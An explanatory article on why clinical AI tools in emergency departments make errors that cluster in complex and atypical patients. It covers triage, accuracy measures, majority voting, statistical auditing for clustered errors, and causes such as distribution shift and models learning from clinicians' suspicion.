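# Clinical AI errors that cluster in complex and atypical patients in emergency care

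## Which patients are meant, and what does AI do in an emergency department?

Emergency departments treat people who arrive without an appointment, at any hour, with any complaint. In the United States, they received more than 143 million visits in 2018. Hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence in this work, mostly programs that learn statistical patterns from old patient records and use them to estimate a new patient's risk. More recently, hospitals and researchers have added language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply.

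A system of either kind can do well on average and still fail repeatedly with one kind of patient. Complex and atypical patients are the ones usually suspected. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, Amiot and Potier (2025) state as fact that language models struggle with rare and atypical cases because they rely on correlations that favour common ones. Their article, written from a French emergency department, is a viewpoint with no new data. The claim may well be right, but it needs testing, which requires knowing where AI is used in a patient's care and what "complex" and "atypical" mean.

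### From home to the ward

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure wakes up nauseous and very tired. She is having a heart attack without chest pain.

She may encounter AI before she leaves home, when she describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot or fills in an online form. British patients already use online forms to contact their general practice or NHS 111, the health service's urgent advice line. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* notes that AI is used in this first sorting in some areas, with little evidence so far on how well it works. In a systematic review of AI in triage, Ashour (2026) found that symptom checkers for patients generally favour sensitivity over specificity, so they miss few sick people but send many well people to hospital. However, a chatbot can use only the information she types, and she has no reason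 to mention her heart.

When patients arrive at the hospital, a nurse performs triage, sorting them by how urgently they need care. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives it only as "over 70%".

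The nurse works through four questions in order:

- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the visit take? Blood tests count as one, a CT scan as another, intravenous fluids as another. Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5.
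- Are the vital signs out of range? For an adult that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen saturation under 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The triage level of the woman with nausea depends on the second question. The handbook warns that heart attacks can cause fatigue, nausea, vomiting or weakness, and a nurse who remembers this will choose level 2. A nurse who suspects a stomach bug will expect blood tests and fluids, and choose level 3. If the woman takes a beta-blocker, a common heart and blood-pressure drug that slows the pulse, the fourth question may not raise concern either. She then waits at level 3, where nurses placed 61% of the 5.3 million visits that Sax and colleagues studied at 21 Californian hospitals.

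Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does, and overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent. Sax and colleagues estimated undertriage at 3.3% and overtriage at 28.9%.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage program that three American emergency departments adopted. Its inputs include age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, the chief complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and ordinary admission. If either of the first two passes a threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose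 another level.

After the tool was introduced, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Patients at those levels often go to a fast-track area, so a patient whose urgency is scored too low can end up without the closest attention. The paper is an economic evaluation whose first author works for Danaher Diagnostics, and it measures revenue and throughput, not missed diagnoses. Another health system, UMass Memorial Health, is expanding an AI aid for its triage nurses, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*.

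While the woman waits, another program may be using her record to estimate her risk of sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection) or deterioration. It updates the estimate as new vital signs or laboratory results come in, and notifies staff when the risk passes a threshold. Amiot and Potier report that such monitoring has shown promise in getting antibiotics to patients sooner, though results vary across populations.

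Then a doctor examines her, perhaps with a language model at hand. The model's main diagnostic use is to draft a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings. *Performance evaluation of large language models* (2026), a study of emergency internal medicine, describes quick, detailed lists as a way to offset the limits on how much a clinician can hold in mind. Researchers have also tested language models for triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several retrospectively in 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki.

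The last step is disposition, the decision to admit, transfer or discharge. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York trained a model on more than a million past visits to predict admission from triage onwards, and compared it with over 500 nurses across nearly 50,000 new visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model was 85.4% accurate and the nurses 81.6%. Another model estimates which arriving patients need a bed and which can sit in a chair. Using it cut the average stay at one hospital by 11 minutes, according to HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026).

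### Atypical, complex, severe, rare

Discussions of AI errors tend to run four properties together. They overlap in real patients, but they are properties of different things.

**Atypical presentation** means that a disease appears without its usual signs. The standard example is a heart attack without chest pain. Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues (2025), in *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, classified the symptoms of 888 consecutive patients with one common form of heart attack. Of these, 81.0% had chest discomfort, 12.2% had breathlessness without it, and 6.9% had only other symptoms, such as pain in the upper abdomen. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (2026) cites a higher figure for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, with almost a third of patients reporting no chest pain on admission. It also notes that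 hospitals have for decades called their heart attack procedure the "chest pain protocol".

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document of European, American and world heart associations, discourages both "typical" and "atypical" because the symptoms that doctors label atypical are more common among women being evaluated for a heart attack, and the label may delay their diagnosis. That is a good reason not to write "atypical" on a chart. The word is still useful for describing frequency, since an AI system that learns from frequencies might make errors on patients whose symptoms are uncommon.

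A **complex** patient has several interacting conditions or treatments. For example, a man with cancer may also take immunosuppressants. The drugs can mute a fever, the cancer can seem to explain his tiredness, and his treatments can disturb his blood counts. A complex patient can still have a textbook presentation. If this man is on chemotherapy and arrives with a fever, he fits one of the handbook's examples of a level 2 patient.

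Complex patients are somewhat more likely to have an atypical presentation. For example, *Do patients with diabetes with new onset acute myocardial infarction present with different symptoms than non-diabetic patients?* drew on interviews with 5,900 people in Augsburg, Germany, after a first heart attack. Those with diabetes reported typical chest pain less often. The difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, and it mostly disappeared in people under 55.

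**Severity** is how much danger the patient is in. An 85-year-old man with sepsis and a normal temperature has both a severe illness and an atypical presentation, and it is easy to blame the severity for an error that the atypical presentation caused. The handbook cautions that older patients may not produce immune or compensatory responses, because of their age or their medicines, so a normal temperature or pulse is weak reassurance. Severity alone often makes an illness easier to recognize. For example, a triage nurse would not assign level 4 to a patient without a pulse.

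**Rarity in the training data** depends on the model as much as on the patient. Training data are the past records from which a model learns statistical patterns. Distribution shift, which takes several forms, is a difference between the patients or records in the training data and those on which the hospital uses the model.

A kidney transplant recipient on three immunosuppressants may be the only such patient a small community hospital sees in a week, but one of many at the referral hospital that performed the transplant. She is equally complex in both places, but a model trained at the referral hospital can learn from many patients like her. Conversely, a healthy child with a sprained wrist is simple, typical and not very ill, but is absent from the records of a hospital that treats only adults.

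Complex patients can be common. In the Californian data, 12.9% of visits, or about one in eight, involved a patient with a high score for coexisting illness, which is one measure of complexity. Patients on chemotherapy made up 3.7% of visits. Those who had recently received immunosuppressants made up only 1.2%, but that was still 64,523 visits. At the same rate, the smallest department in the study, with 28,000 visits a year, would have about 340 such visits.

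The remedy depends on which of the four is causing the errors. If it is rarity, more records from such patients should help. But when patients present atypically, the telling sign may be missing from the record, and even many more records with the same gap may help very little.

### Measuring how well a system does

Suppose that a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. The numbers are invented.

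| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires, here 30 of 40, or 75%. For comparison, Sax and colleagues found that when nurses used the Emergency Severity Index, its sensitivity for critical illness was 66%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom no alert fires, here 870 of 960, or about 91%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 120, or 25%.

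Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 8 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 6 of them but also flag 93 patients without sepsis, and its positive predictive value would drop to 6%.

These three figures require a threshold, the level of risk at which the alert fires, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ashour pooled four studies of AI triage for critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an AUROC of 0.874, with a predicted range of 0.803 to 0.922 for a new study.

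AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a separate measure, calibration, is needed to check whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should have the condition. A model that predicts half of every patient's true risk has the same AUROC as one that predicts the true risks, but it is badly calibrated. Ashour found that the studies often did not fully report calibration or performance at particular thresholds, both of which a hospital would need before setting an alert.

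### Why emergency care is a hard setting

Little information is available at triage. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list include no blood tests or electrocardiograms, because these usually haven't been done yet. They also don't include current medicines, so the beta-blocker that keeps a pulse at 88, or the drug that lowers a fever, would be reflected only indirectly, through the patient's recorded diagnoses.

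Emergency staff also have little time, and haste affects both patients and their records. The handbook says that nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose a triage level based on the beds available instead of the patient's condition. A model trained to reproduce nurses' levels would learn some of that habit.

Many different diseases can cause the same complaint. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for the American government's health research agency, links dizziness to missed strokes, back pain to missed spinal abscesses, and abdominal pain to a longer list of missed diseases that includes heart attacks, disease of the aorta, appendicitis and cancer. Most dizzy people are not having a stroke. The review estimates that of nearly 5 million American emergency visits a year for dizziness and vertigo, more than a million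 have a benign cause in the inner ear.

Emergency departments often never learn how a case turned out. Newman-Toker and colleagues write that systematic patient follow-up generally gives the strongest data on diagnostic error but is rarely available. Researchers therefore rely on malpractice claims, incident reports and chart reviews done after something has gone wrong, all of which over-represent errors that did visible harm. The reviewers estimate that inner-ear disease is probably misdiagnosed in more than 800,000 cases a year, yet it appears in none of the top-ten lists drawn from claims and incident reports.

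Suppose the woman with nausea gets a blood test and intravenous fluids, feels a little better and goes home, and a different hospital finds the heart attack two days later. Sax and colleagues judged triage by what happened during the visit. Under their definitions, level 3 was correct for her because she used two kinds of resource and needed no critical intervention. The first hospital's records show no admission, surgery or intensive care. If that hospital later trains a triage model on those outcomes, she goes into the training data as a low-risk patient.

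## How do clustered errors differ from random ones?

Suppose a triage tool gave the woman with nausea a low-risk score. The error may be random, since any tool with a 5% error rate is sometimes wrong. Or the tool may give the same low score to almost every woman who has a heart attack without chest pain. The two possibilities look identical after one visit, but they differ greatly in how many people get hurt and in what a hospital can do about it.

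### Error as a probability that depends on the patient

A tool's errors are random if every patient has the same probability of getting a wrong answer, regardless of age, pulse, chief complaint or anything else the tool receives, and each run of the tool is independent of the others. Errors are clustered if that probability is much higher in an identifiable kind of patient than in the rest. In both cases, the overall error rate is the average of the probability over all the patients the tool meets.

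The mathematics comes from research on safety-critical software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied a proposal to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions and let the majority decide. They proved that the programs fail independently only if essentially every input would make the same share of such programs fail, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

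Almost every tool will have an error rate, e(x), that varies somewhat from patient to patient, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. The important questions are how much it varies and whether anyone can tell in advance which patients have the high values.

Many hospital risk models always give the same output for the same input. For a fully described patient, the e(x) of such a model is either 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which patient arrives next. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make the same point about software in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, but nobody can predict when that input will next arrive. For these models, e(x) is more useful as an average over a type of patient, such as everyone having a heart attack without chest pain.

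### Two tools that each make 500 errors

In this example with invented numbers, an emergency department receives 10,000 visits, 500 of them from patients with an atypical presentation. Tool A is wrong for 5% of typical patients and 5% of atypical ones. Tool B is wrong for 3% of typical patients and 43% of atypical ones. With either tool, an error harms 1% of the typical patients it affects and 20% of the atypical ones.

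| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,500 typical patients | 475 | 285 |
| Errors in 500 atypical patients | 25 | 215 |
| All errors | 500 | 500 |
| Typical patients harmed | 4.75 | 2.85 |
| Atypical patients harmed | 5 | 43 |
| All patients harmed | 9.75 | 45.85 |

Both tools are 95% accurate, and tool B is better for 19 out of 20 patients, but it harms about 46 people, while tool A harms about 10.

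Much of this difference comes from the assumption that errors do more damage in atypical patients. That is plausible because a nurse will probably overrule a tool that gives a low score to a man clutching his chest, but may well agree if it gives one to a woman with nausea.

The general rule needs one more quantity. Let h(x) be the probability that an error, if the tool makes one, harms patient x. The expected harm per visit is the average of e(x) × h(x). To find that average, write each factor as its mean plus a deviation from the mean, and multiply out. The terms with only one deviation average to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. This leaves:

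expected harm = mean error × mean harm per error + covariance of error and harm

The covariance is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive if errors are more common in the patients they hurt more. The mean harm per error is an average over all patients, including those for whom the tool is right.

In the example, the mean harm per error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. Multiplying by the mean error of 5% gives 0.0975%, which is 9.75 people in 10,000 visits. Tool A's covariance is zero because its error rate doesn't vary, so its total is 9.75. For tool B, typical patients are 2 percentage points below the mean error and 0.95 points below the mean harm, while atypical patients are 38 points and 18.05 points above. The covariance is therefore:

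0.95 × 0.02 × 0.0095 + 0.05 × 0.38 × 0.1805 = 0.00361

That is another 36.1 people, for a total of 45.85.

The covariance can also be negative. A tool that made all 500 of its errors in typical patients would harm 5 people, about half as many as tool A. If errors were equally harmful in everyone, tools A and B would do the same total harm, but 43% of tool B's harm would fall on the 5% of patients who are atypical.

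### Asking again

A hospital that distrusts a single answer can ask for several. This is easy with a language model, which chooses its words partly by chance and may answer differently each time. Suppose that the hospital runs tool A three times for each patient and takes the majority answer. The vote is wrong if at least two runs are wrong, and for independent runs the probability of that is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

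The error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the 500 errors fall to about 73.

For a patient with error probability e, the same calculation gives a 3e² − 2e³ chance that the vote is wrong. A 3% risk of error falls to about 0.3%, but a 43% risk falls only to about 40%. Voting does not help a patient on whom every run fails. Tool B's errors would fall from 500 to about 223, so the hospital could truthfully report that voting had more than halved its error rate. However, 198 of the remaining errors would be in atypical patients, and the tool would still harm about 40 people.

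Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each atypical patient has an independent 43% chance of an error on every run. If tool B always fails on the same 215 atypical patients, the vote corrects none of those errors.

When the risk of error, e, is above 50%, voting increases it, for example from 60% to 65%. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for programs. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models, where extra calls improved performance on easy questions but worsened it on difficult ones.

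Majority voting produced small gains in a medical test. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. For eight of the models, they also took the majority answer from repeated runs, usually 20 per question. Without reference material, voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. High-risk errors were wrong answers that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

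Combining different systems should help more, since they may have different weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Majority votes among three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single versions.

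Wind and colleagues found less benefit from combining language models. They tested four groups of three models, and on average a group's vote was slightly less accurate than its best model. Without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions, and their agreement would have reassured a doctor who saw it.

### The next hospital and the next patient

The woman with nausea had a second chance because a different hospital saw her two days later. If both hospitals use the same model and she describes the same symptoms, the model may well give her the same low score. Suppose two hospitals use different tools, each of which misses 43% of atypical patients, and the misses are independent. Then both hospitals will miss about 18% of the atypical patients who visit both. If they share one tool that always gives the same answer to the same input, both will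 miss the same 43%.

Researchers call this reliance on a shared system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each institution but produce worse results overall than noisier, independent judgments, because its failures are correlated.

Clustered errors also mislead users about a tool's accuracy. In 100 visits, a nurse using tool B will see about 95 typical patients and five atypical ones. The tool will be right for about 92 of the typical patients and wrong for about two of the atypical ones. She may never hear about those two errors, because emergency departments often don't learn how a case turned out. She could reasonably conclude that the tool is about 97% accurate, and then rely on it for the next atypical patient, for whom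 its accuracy is 57%. Tool A is equally accurate for both groups, so her estimate from typical patients would hold for everyone. Measuring how much clinicians over-rely on AI in this way requires experiments.

A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the model Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer to 77 of 200 medical questions under all five prompt styles. The paper calls this "reliable incorrectness" and warns that clinicians may mistake such stability for knowledge. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for scores on medical benchmarks, more consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes from a clinician-validated catalogue.

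### Repeated failure on the same cases

A simple way to detect clustering is to run a tool twice on the same 10,000 visits and count the patients for whom both runs are wrong. If tool A's runs are independent, we expect 5% of 5%, or 25 patients. For tool B, if each patient's errors are also independent between runs, we expect about 9 typical patients and 92 atypical ones, or 101 in total. If a tool with a 5% error rate always fails on the same patients, both runs are wrong for 500 patients.

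These counts follow from a result of Eckhardt and Lee, explained by Littlewood and colleagues. The probability of a double failure is the square of the mean error plus the variance of e(x), which is the average squared distance of e(x) from its mean. For tool B, that gives 0.0025 + 0.0076, or 0.0101. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which programs fail on 0.58% of demands on average. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of demands. The true figure in the example is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

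The intraclass correlation, written ρ, expresses the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between patients, as opposed to differences between runs on the same patient. When each answer is simply right or wrong and p is the overall error rate, the formula is:

ρ = variance of e(x) / (p × (1 − p))

Tool A has a ρ of 0. Tool B has a ρ of 0.0076 / 0.0475, or 0.16, if each run on a given patient has an independent chance of error. A tool that always fails on the same patients has a ρ of 1.

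The intraclass correlation, ρ, also determines how much information repeated runs add. With m runs per patient, the **design effect** is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

For example, suppose a hospital tests a language model on 200 recorded cases, ten times each, and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6, or 6.4, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 313 independent ones. If the measured error rate is 5%, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 1.2 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 0.5 points, which is much too small. To make the estimate much more precise, the hospital would need more patients. More runs would barely help, because each case is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers,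 however many times it is run, which limits the 200 cases to 333.

Correlations of this size are common in language models. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge, ten times per item, whether answers matched a reference. On the part of the test where half the answers were right, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from about 0.30 to 0.77 on two other benchmarks, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark.

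None of those tests involved patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used patients' questions about respiratory illness. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers in 94% of 150 repeated pairs, and Grok 4.1 in 84.7%. These percentages are not intraclass correlations, and they include all the questions that a model got right both times. There are also individual cases of repeated failure, such as one scenario that ChatGPT Health repeatedly got wrong in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

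Even when errors cluster, ρ can be low if errors are rare or few patients are affected. Tool B's ρ is only 0.16, for example, but it is 14 times as likely to be wrong about an atypical patient as about a typical one. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found that variation between runs was consistently larger than variation between scenarios, with a ρ between almost zero and 0.31 depending on the model and the measure. The values near zero suggest random error, but the higher ones are not evidence against clustering.

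A high ρ doesn't prove clustering either. A risk model that always gives the same output for the same input has a ρ of 1 across repeated runs, even if the patients it gets wrong have nothing in common. The errors count as clustered only if those patients belong to a recognizable group.

On each of the 15 worst questions in the radiology test, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error. The published counts imply that these questions, 7.5% of the test, produced about 46% of all high-risk errors. But the questions covered the chest, brain, abdomen and muscles, so a hospital could not tell from the list which patients to worry about.

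Models can fail on the same patients without sharing a defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than expected under independence if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The miss is the same for the patient either way, but when a hospital is deciding whether to use the tool, it matters whether its own doctors would have missed the same patients.

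### What would count against clustering

A hospital can test whether a particular tool's errors cluster if it decides beforehand what result would count against clustering. It might compare heart attack patients with and without chest pain, and decide that a difference of 5 percentage points in error rate would matter. Suppose the tool is wrong for 5% of a large number of patients with chest pain, and for 25 of 500 patients without it. The 95% confidence interval for the second group runs from about 3% to 7%, which rules out a difference of that size and so refutes clustering in patients without chest pain for this tool. One error in 20 patients is also 5%, but the confidence interval would be too wide to rule out that difference.

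The hospital should also compare equally ill patients, in case the tool does badly on patients without chest pain only because more of them are in shock.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, show how to put simultaneous bounds on a model's performance in many groups, so that an auditor can flag some groups and certify that performance is adequate in others.

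It is much harder to rule out clustered errors than to find one cluster. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, start from the hypothesis that no group above a certain size falls below a performance threshold. One failing group refutes this hypothesis, but a passed audit supports it only if the auditor's search was good enough to find any failing group that existed.

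Chance variation can also easily look like a cluster. Suppose a hospital records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient. It can define 1,160 groups by combining up to three of them, such as diabetic women who arrive by ambulance. If the tool is equally accurate in every group and the hospital tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 58 groups will seem to have unusual error rates by chance alone. Someone will probably be able to think of a plausible clinical explanation even for these chance results.

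*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such analyses, warns against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. It applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. With 1,160 tests, the most extreme result would pass only if chance alone would produce one that extreme less than once in about 23,000 tries. A correction that strict will also hide real clusters, especially in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the power to detect a difference fell sharply as groups became more specific, and that standard p-values were unreliable in very small groups.

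Checking the results repeatedly as cases come in causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who keeps looking at an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong. In their alternative, the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new case that the tool will fail. The odds are set so that no betting strategy makes money on average if no group is below the threshold. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches 20 can stop and declare a failure, whichever groups she chose.

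More simply, a hospital can search last year's visits as freely as it likes, write down the one or two groups that look worst, and then count the errors in those groups over the next year. If, for example, the high error rate among diabetic women who arrive by ambulance was a fluke, it will probably drop back towards everyone else's.

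## Why would errors concentrate in patients unlike the training data?

If the high error rate persists for another year, the hospital has a real cluster to explain. At least five mechanisms could cause it, and several can affect the same model. Alternatively, these patients may be hard for any observer to diagnose because their signs overlap with those of a harmless condition.

### Rare groups count for little in training

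Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit past records as closely as possible. The measure of misfit is the loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. The usual method minimizes the average loss over all the records. If the patients fall into groups, that average is:

average loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the records × average loss in the group)

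A group that makes up 1% of the records has a weight of 0.01. Suppose training can produce one of two models.

| | Loss in typical patients | Loss in atypical patients | Average if 1% are atypical | Average if 5% are atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.112 | 0.120 |

Compared with model 1, model 2 halves the loss in atypical patients and is barely worse for the rest. Training still produces model 1 unless atypical patients make up more than about 3% of the records.

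The example assumes a trade-off between the groups. A model flexible enough to treat them separately could have a loss of 0.10 in one and 0.30 in the other, and the weights would hardly matter. But it would still have only a few records of the smaller group to learn from. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the tests they had, adds that a group's share of the data may reflect only how often clinicians ordered that combination of tests.

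Developers may not notice the problem if one label covers several groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of images. The label "heart attack" also covers different groups. In Altstidl and colleagues' series, a model could miss every patient who had neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness and still catch 93% of the heart attacks. Recording age and sex may not expose such a group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata available to developers.

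Complex patients also tend to have few close matches in the data, because each added condition multiplies the number of possible combinations. At the rates in the Californian triage data, a department with 28,000 visits a year would get about a thousand from patients on chemotherapy and a few hundred from patients recently given immunosuppressants. If the two treatments were unrelated, only about 12 visits would involve both, and one or two of those would also involve a high score for coexisting illness. The real numbers are higher because these characteristics are related, but each further fact about a patient still shrinks the group. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million possible combinations, about 37 for every visit that year.

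A model can assess a patient with no close precedent in its training data by combining effects it has learned separately, such as how chemotherapy and a normal temperature each change a patient's risk. It goes wrong when those effects interact. A normal temperature is reassuring in most people, but much less so in someone whose drugs suppress fever, and a model can learn that only from patients on such drugs.

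If these errors occur because the training data contains too few similar patients, error rates should be higher for patients with fewer close matches in the data, even among patients who are equally ill. Error rates should also fall when training gives these underrepresented patients more weight.

### The patients or the records change

Distribution shift can cause errors even if the model fitted its training data well. Write x for the information the model receives about a patient and y for the outcome. The probability of each combination, p(x, y), can be split in two ways:

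p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard kinds of data shift by which of two probabilities changes, p(y | x) or p(x | y). Here p(y | x) is the risk for a patient with record x, and p(x | y) is how often patients with outcome y have that record.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patient records, p(x), while the risk for any given record, p(y | x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a hospital uses a model trained on younger patients to assess older ones. A model that had learned the correct risk for every possible record would still predict risks correctly after the shift. But real models learn risks well only where they had plenty of training records, so errors rise among the 85-year-olds but not among the 30-year-olds.

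Label shift is a change in p(y), how common the outcome is, while p(x | y), the distribution of patient features given the outcome, stays the same. Suppose a sepsis model is trained at a hospital where 4% of patients have sepsis and used at one where 8% do. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis at the second hospital are about 2.1 times what the model estimates.

| Model's estimate | Correct risk at the new hospital | Underestimate |
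|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The patients in the middle, whose signs point both ways, get the worst estimates.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. Butler and colleagues mention the redefinition of sepsis, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. An old man with failing kidneys and little sign of inflammation may count as septic only under the new definition, and a model trained on the old labels will tend to miss him. It will do as well as before on a feverish patient with failing kidneys, who meets both definitions.

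In a fourth kind of shift, p(x | y) changes and p(y) does not, so the same disease looks different in the patient's record. Butler and colleagues give the example of a change in imaging equipment. Drugs could have a similar effect. If more of a hospital's patients start taking beta-blockers, more of those with sepsis will have a normal pulse, and the extra errors will occur in patients who take the drug.

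A hospital can look for signs of each kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the model should be as accurate as before for the kinds of patient it was trained on. Label shift should leave its ranking of patients within similar groups intact, and a single correction to the odds should fix its estimates. Under concept shift, patients with the same record have different risks at the training hospital and the new one, and the model can learn the difference only from new labels.

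Butler and colleagues write that several things usually change together in healthcare, and that the same statistical pattern can have different causes. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and statisticians reweight the training records to match the new patients. This doesn't help because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the monitors.

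### The model learns from what clinicians did

Hospital records describe what clinicians suspected as well as what patients had. For example, patients usually get a troponin test, which checks for damage to the heart muscle, because a clinician suspected a heart problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimizing average loss does not separate signs of illness from signs that a clinician is already worried. A model that relies on signs of worry can do very well with patients whom staff already suspect are ill, but give a low risk score to a woman whose heart attack causes nausea because nobody ordered the test.

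Clinicians' actions carry a lot of information. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges. The models had no vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes, yet they predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record. Some of that performance must come from age and other facts known at admission, so it doesn't measure the contribution of clinicians' orders alone.

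The direct test of whether a model depends on clinicians' suspicion is to score only the predictions it made before anyone showed suspicion. Yang and colleagues cite a fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 when an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alert, was scored this way. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found only a small drop for its successor in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the size of a drop does not measure how much a model depended on clinicians.

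One response is to train models only on information recorded before clinicians suspect illness. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) blamed disappointing sepsis alerts partly on tests that clinicians order only once they suspect illness. According to the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, Prasad's team built an emergency department model that uses only data available at triage. Removing test orders from a model's inputs may not be enough, because nurses also measure blood pressure more often when they are worried about a patient.

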